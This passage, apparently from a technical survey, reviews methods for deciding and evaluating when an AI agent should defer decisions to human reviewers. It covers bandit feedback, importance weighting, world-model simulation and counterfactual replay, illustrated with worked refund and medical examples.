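Wei's policy can still stop a good agent from acting. When the estimate falls below the current threshold, the system stops acting, receives no more results and never starts again. The policy allows this because the expected loss from another trial would exceed the expected gain. Wei shows that an operator who instead cares about the average payoff over an endless future, without discounting later cases, should always leave some chance of acting.

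Lenders get this kind of feedback, although repayment can take months to observe. A company could apply the policy to a refund agent if it already knew how well reviewers do. For the odd claims, reviewers were worth 85% after costs, so c would be 0.85. The policy, like random releases, is unsuitable for actions as harmful as deleting a customer's database.

### When each path reveals only its own payoff

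*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers a system with several experts, whose availability and skill can change. The paper assumes bandit feedback, like that in the refund log, so when the system's own answer is wrong, it doesn't find out the correct one.

The paper's algorithm usually picks the option with the highest score. On case number t, it instead picks at random among all possible answers and available experts with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half. This probability falls to 10% at the 1,000th case and 1% at the millionth. The algorithm learns from the results using inverse propensity weighting. Under the paper's assumptions about the scoring model, regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3).

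Dang and colleagues also prove a better rate, √T, under a "concentrated-score condition", but the result has little relevance to useful deferral. The condition scores each possible answer by its probability of being correct and each expert by their expected value after costs. One option must have nearly all of the total score, at least 99% for a horizon of 10,000. The answers' probabilities add up to 1 and no expert can be worth more than 1, so an expert's share cannot exceed half. The condition therefore holds only when one answer is almost certainly right and the available experts are nearly worthless. An expert who guesses at random among four answers would usually be valuable enough to violate it.

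In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with help from three simulated experts. Each expert knew two categories at the start, and these changed during the test. The system learned to send articles to experts who were likely to classify them correctly. Its update method differed from the one the theory covers, so the test doesn't confirm the regret bound.

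A deployed agent would have the feedback the algorithm requires if someone promptly checked every result. A bigger obstacle is that the algorithm sometimes answers at random, so a refund agent would occasionally pay or refuse a claim for no reason. An operator could restrict the random choice to accepting the agent's proposal or deferring to an available reviewer, but the system would then learn nothing about answers the agent never proposes.

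### Correcting an expert's answer

An expert who is always wrong in the same way can still be useful. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that makes a numerical forecast and can pay to see an expert's forecast before committing to a final one. Suppose the system's temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4. An expert's forecasts are 3 degrees too warm on average, and their errors have a variance of 1. The expert's average squared error is therefore 3² + 1 = 10, which is worse than the system's, but subtracting 3 degrees from each forecast reduces it to 1.

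The self-confirming error can return here in a new form. The expert's forecasts perform badly until the system learns the correction. If the system stops buying them for that reason, it never collects the data needed to learn the correction. Montreuil and colleagues therefore limit how much these early losses affect the estimate of an expert's value, and they add a bonus for experts whose value is still uncertain. Regret then grows no faster than √T log T if their models of the correction and of the remaining error are right.

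Including fees, their method cost less than seven alternatives on all four test streams. On weather data from Jena in Germany, its average cost was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best alternative. But the alternatives had to use the experts' forecasts unchanged. When the researchers let two other buying rules correct forecasts in the same way, one of them did equally well on three of the four streams. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from correcting the forecasts rather than from deciding better when to buy them.

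The method assumes that the system always learns the true outcome and that consulting the expert doesn't change it. An agent that forecasts temperatures or product demand may well get such feedback. A refund agent usually doesn't, because the outcome depends on its decision.

### When reviewers refuse to provide a label

In the work described so far, every request for a label produces one. In practice, a doctor may decline to order a biopsy, or an insurance investigator may consider a claim too remote to visit. Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky, in *SEL-BALD* (2024), study how a model should choose its requests when people can refuse them. Refusals still take people's time, so in the experiments considering a request costs 1 and producing a label costs a further 5.

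Let e(x) be the probability that a reviewer accepts a request about case x, and I(x) the amount the label would be expected to teach the model. The expected information from the request is

e(x) · I(x).

Suppose reviewers accept 5% of requests for a label worth 10 units of information and 80% of requests for a label worth 3 units. The expected values per request are 0.5 and 2.4 units, so the model should request the less informative label. That label also has a lower total cost, at 6.25 compared with 25 for the more informative one, which reviewers would accept only once in every 20 requests on average.

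The model doesn't know e(x) at the start, so it has to learn it from past acceptances and refusals. One version of the method adds a bonus for requests that would teach the model more about the reviewers' behaviour:

e(x) · I(x) + information about whether reviewers accept.

The bonus shrinks as refusals become more predictable, and the model then concentrates on useful labels that it is likely to get.

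Most deployed agents could collect this feedback by recording every request and whether a reviewer answered it. The method uses reviewers' time better, but it can't supply labels for cases they always refuse. Hidden confounding can also bias the labels it collects, for example if an investigator accepts only claims that sound suspicious in an unrecorded phone call. Random audits that the investigator can't refuse would measure the size of this bias.

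## Evaluating deferral inside long tasks

An agent handling a refund claim chooses once between acting and deferring. An agent that repairs software or arranges a trip may take dozens of steps, and it could defer at any of them. Y(act) and Y(defer) then don't fully specify the outcomes, because the result of deferring at step 3 also depends on who handles the later steps.

Suppose a refund takes two steps, finding the customer's order and paying. The agent finds the right order 80% of the time, and a reviewer always does. At the payment step, the agent never notices a wrong order, but a reviewer would correct 90% of wrong orders. Each review carries a penalty of 0.05.

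| Who handles the payment | Value if the agent finds the order | Value if a reviewer finds it | Advantage of deferring the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Reviewer | 0.93 | 0.90 | −0.03 |

Whether to defer the search depends entirely on what happens to the payment. The deferral advantage at step t therefore needs a later rule π in its definition:

τₜ(h) = E[Y(defer at t, then follow π) − Y(act at t, then follow π) | h],

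where h is everything recorded before that step. The definition must also state whether the reviewer takes one step or finishes the task.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, build such a rule for a fixed treatment policy. They use only a log of clinicians' decisions, from which they estimate many plausible models of how patients respond to treatment. They then work backwards from the last step, so that when they compare deferring with not deferring at one step, they already have the rule for later steps. The system defers if, in more than a chosen share of the models, the benefit of letting the clinician take this step exceeds the penalty for deferring.

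That criterion counts the models in which the agent's choice is better but ignores how much better or worse it is. If the agent's choice is slightly better in nine models out of ten and disastrous in the tenth, a threshold of one half still lets the agent act. The method also needs overlap between the clinicians' choices and the agent's.

### How the weights multiply

Inverse propensity weighting extends to long tasks, but the weight now has a factor for every step. Let μ be the old rule and dₜ the logged choice to act or defer at step t. A run of H steps gets the weight

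ρ₁:H = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H, with ρₜ = π(dₜ | hₜ) / μ(dₜ | hₜ).

Suppose the old system deferred at random 10% of the time at each of 20 steps, and the reviewer handed control back after each deferred step. Only about 12% of runs (0.9²⁰) contain no deferral. To evaluate a rule that never defers, we count each of these runs about eight times and ignore the rest. Rules that do defer are harder to evaluate.

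| New rule | Matching runs per 1,000 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Never defers, 20 steps | 122 | 8.2 |
| Defers only at step 10 | 13.5 | 74 |
| Defers only at steps 10 and 15 | 1.5 | 666 |
| Never defers, 100 steps | 0.03 | about 37,600 |

Overlap holds at every step in this example, but almost no long run matches a given rule from beginning to end. An operator can reduce this problem by making random draws at only a few important steps. With three draws per run, 73% of runs contain no deferral, but the operator then learns nothing from the log about deferring at other steps.

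These weights are at least manageable because only the deferral rule changes. The agent and the reviewer behave as before, so their probabilities cancel. If the company also replaces the agent, the weight must include the probability of every action under both versions. In tests reported in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), these ratios spanned between 16 and 30 orders of magnitude.

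### Saving part of a run

Per-decision weighting reduces the waste when a task produces rewards along the way. A reward at step 3 can't depend on a deferral at step 15, so it needs only the first three factors. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the two estimates for a run, leaving out discounting, as

whole run: ρ₁:H × (r₁ + … + r_H)

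per decision: ρ₁:₁ r₁ + ρ₁:₂ r₂ + … + ρ₁:H r_H.

In the 20-step example, if every step produces a reward, whole-run weighting uses 12% of the recorded rewards to evaluate a rule that never defers, while per-decision weighting uses 40%. Per-decision weighting has no advantage if the only reward is for success at the end, as in many agent tasks.

The sequential doubly robust estimator can use part of a run even then. It needs a model Q̂(h, d) that predicts the final value of choosing d now and following the new rule afterwards. V̂(h) is the same prediction for the choice the new rule would make. Starting from the last step, with G after the end set to zero, Jiang and Li calculate

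Gₜ = V̂(hₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ − Q̂(hₜ, dₜ)],

and average G₁ over all runs.

Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance of success for an agent that never defers. After the agent's third action the prediction rises to 70%, where it stays until a random deferral at step 11. Ordinary weighting discards this run. In the doubly robust formula, ρ₁₁ is zero, so G₁₁ is simply the prediction of 0.70. Working back to the start gives

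G₁ = 0.60 + 0.10/0.9³ = 0.737.

The run still provides evidence that the first ten steps went better than expected. As with a single decision, the estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are known and the company trains the prediction model on separate runs.

Even a perfect prediction model can't remove all the noise. Jiang and Li prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate that makes no assumption about which histories are equivalent. In the 20-step example, if chance affects the outcome only after the last step, that limit is 8.2 times the variance from running the new rule directly. The company would need at least 8,200 logged runs to match the precision of a live trial of 1,000 runs. The limit is much lower if most of the uncertainty is resolved early.

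Jiang and Li tested the estimator on 100-step runs of a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They varied how much the new rule differed from the old one, and the estimator was more accurate than either weighting method in all four cases. On a sailing problem, self-normalised weighting was as accurate as the estimator in two of the four cases. Both problems have only a few state variables, so their outcomes are far easier to predict than the rest of a software repair.

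Some bias may be worth accepting in return for less noise. *MAGIC*, the estimator in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), combines doubly robust estimates with those of a learned model. It relies on the model for the parts of a run where the model is accurate, and on weighting where missing information makes the model inaccurate. In most tests it matched or beat the better of the two methods, though in one the model alone was slightly more accurate.

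### Simulating the agent in a learned world

Matching similar outputs is another way to avoid enormous weights. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) evaluate a new language model by aligning its unlabelled answers by meaning with an older model's human-labelled ones. In a long task, however, the agent's later answers depend on how the environment responds to its earlier ones, so collecting them requires either the real environment or a simulation of it.

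Liu and colleagues train such a simulation, called a world model, on logged runs. It represents each observation, such as a web page, as 64 numbers. The agent under test reads a translated version of these numbers and chooses an action. A diffusion model then gradually turns random noise into the next observation. At each stage, the method steers the result towards observations that fit the action and lead to further actions the agent is likely to take. The cycle repeats with the new observation, without using the real environment.

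The tests covered HotpotQA, ALFWorld, the science simulator ScienceWorld and a simulated shop called WebShop. For each agent, the researchers created five versions by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They ran every version in the real benchmark and checked whether the world model ranked them in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

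| Method | Average rank correlation | Lowest of six comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion world model | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted value function | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct prediction from logged runs | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The order was easy to predict because more random actions nearly always make an agent worse. Before the researchers corrected it, the fitted value function scored about 0.9 in every comparison because its formula lowers the estimate as the random share rises. The world model's results also varied between repetitions. For one ALFWorld agent, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 over five random seeds, and the reported 0.80 came from averaging the estimates before computing the correlation. A sixth comparison, which mixed versions of two differently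 trained HotpotQA agents, is better evidence. Its correlation was 0.81 over ten versions.

The estimated values themselves were far too high.

| Agent | Real score, no random actions | Estimate | Real score, all actions random | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, earlier version | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
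| ALFWorld, later version | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

The world model gave a score of 0.778 to an agent that acted at random and never succeeded. This may be partly because the pseudocode in the paper's appendix appears to score a simulated run by its resemblance to successful logged runs, whereas the main text describes a predicted reward. A resemblance score can rank agents even if its values are far from their success rates.

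Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures ranking, not calibration, but a deferral rule depends on the size of the difference between the agent and the reviewer. None of their experiments included a reviewer, but suppose one performed like the later ALFWorld agent and the company's agent acted at random. With a review cost of 0.05, deferring would actually gain 0.20. The simulation would show a loss of 0.036, so the company would let the random agent continue. The company could not detect the problem from the world model's training statistics either, because the researchers found no consistent relation between the model's prediction losses and the accuracy of its evaluations.

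A simulator is least reliable for the actions a company most wants to test. If the old rule deferred every proposal to delete a database, the log contains no deletions by the agent, so the simulator has no such cases to base its predictions on. This is the missing-overlap problem again, but it can go unnoticed because simulated runs can look plausible. Reviewers may have approved some deletions, but probably only the safe ones, so a simulator trained on them could learn that deleting databases is harmless.

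### Replaying a recorded run with one action changed

So far this section has considered how a rule performs on average. After a costly failure, a company may instead ask whether deferring at step 7 would have prevented it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) separates this question from ordinary off-policy evaluation because it concerns one particular run, including the chance events that affected it.

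Answering it requires a structural causal model, which treats the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a hidden random input:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ).

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) sets out a procedure for using one:

1. Infer which values of the hidden inputs could have produced the recorded run.
2. Replace the action, or the whole rule.
3. Simulate the run again with the same hidden inputs.

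This method keeps the randomness of the recorded run, so a customer who was impatient in that run is impatient in the new one too. However, it uses only a model of the environment. Prefix branching restores the real environment but usually gets fresh randomness after the branch.

Logs, and even randomised trials, don't show how the outcome of one action relates to the outcome another action would have had in the same case. Suppose the company knows for certain that reviewers settle 90% of odd claims correctly and the agent 60%, and a reviewer got a particular claim wrong. Those two rates don't determine whether the agent would have got it right, because they fit two different accounts. The agent might succeed only on claims that reviewers also get right, in which case it would have got this one wrong. Or it might succeed on all of the 10% that reviewers get wrong and on another 50% that they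 get right, in which case it would have got this one right.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability after the alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

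The run ended in outcome 2. We can model the luck by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and giving each outcome a stretch of that range. If the stretches are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative action would certainly have led to outcome 3. Swapping the last two stretches changes the answer to outcome 4 but leaves every probability in the table the same.

The first answer is odd, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with an assumption called counterfactual stability. A different outcome can replace the observed one only if the change of action multiplied its probability by a larger factor. Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome j a random bonus gⱼ and selects the outcome with the largest

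log pⱼ + gⱼ.

The method replays the run by keeping the bonuses that fit the observed outcome and substituting the new probabilities. In the example, this gives a 77% chance that outcome 2 would have happened again and a 23% chance of outcome 4. The assumption is sensible, but no data can test it.

Both accounts give the same average over all runs. In the refund example, both imply that the agent succeeds on 60% of claims. A company can therefore choose a deferral rule without knowing which structural model is right. It needs a structural model only to explain a particular run or assign blame for it.

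### A wrong answer that exposed its own cause

Oberst and Sontag tested counterfactual replay on simulated patients with sepsis. The simulated doctors followed a nearly optimal policy, with 5% random variation. The researchers recorded 1,000 patients, removed glucose levels and diabetes from the record, and trained a new treatment policy on what was left. Self-normalised weighting, ordinary simulation in the learned model and counterfactual replay all rated the new policy above the doctors', although it was actually much worse.

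Replay could not correct the error because it used the same faulty model, but it did identify patients whose records were worth checking. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. One such patient's full record showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. In the incomplete data, patients whose other vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped, so the model had learned to stop it.

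A company could use replay in the same way, by asking reviewers to examine the runs where a simulator most strongly favours the agent over the recorded decision. This works only if the reviewers have information the simulator lacked, such as the full customer correspondence.

### Bounds in place of a single causal model

In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) avoid assuming the Gumbel-max model. They use logged runs to calculate a confidence interval for the probability of every transition, then derive the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any compatible causal model allows. The bounds still assume counterfactual stability and a related condition, that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the replay. Without these two assumptions, the range is often 0% to 100%.

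In a test on a small grid, the true value of the new policy was 333.

| Data used to estimate the transitions | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

More data narrows the range, but it is still 138 points wide even when the probabilities are known exactly. Anyone who knew the probabilities could find the average of 333 by ordinary simulation, so these bounds are a poor way to evaluate a rule overall. They are more useful for a single run, where the remaining width reflects uncertainty about the causal model.

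Lally and colleagues also search for the fewest changes of action that would have guaranteed a better expected result. In one grid run that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most replays, and changing two let more than 60% of replays reach the goal. The same search could identify the steps at which an agent should have deferred. When the researchers used the Gumbel-max model instead, they often underestimated how many changes were needed. Policies based on the Gumbel-max model also did worse under the least favourable causal model, with an average value of −4.8 on a task called Frozen Lake, compared with 34.6 for policies based on the bounds. This comparison favours the bounds because they are designed for the worst case.

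The method needs a limited list of states and, in these experiments, advance knowledge of which transitions are possible. A grid or a simplified patient record meets those conditions. To apply the method to an agent that reads email and browses the web, someone would first have to reduce the agent's situation to a manageable number of categories, and any detail lost in doing so can make the replay inaccurate, as the missing glucose readings did.
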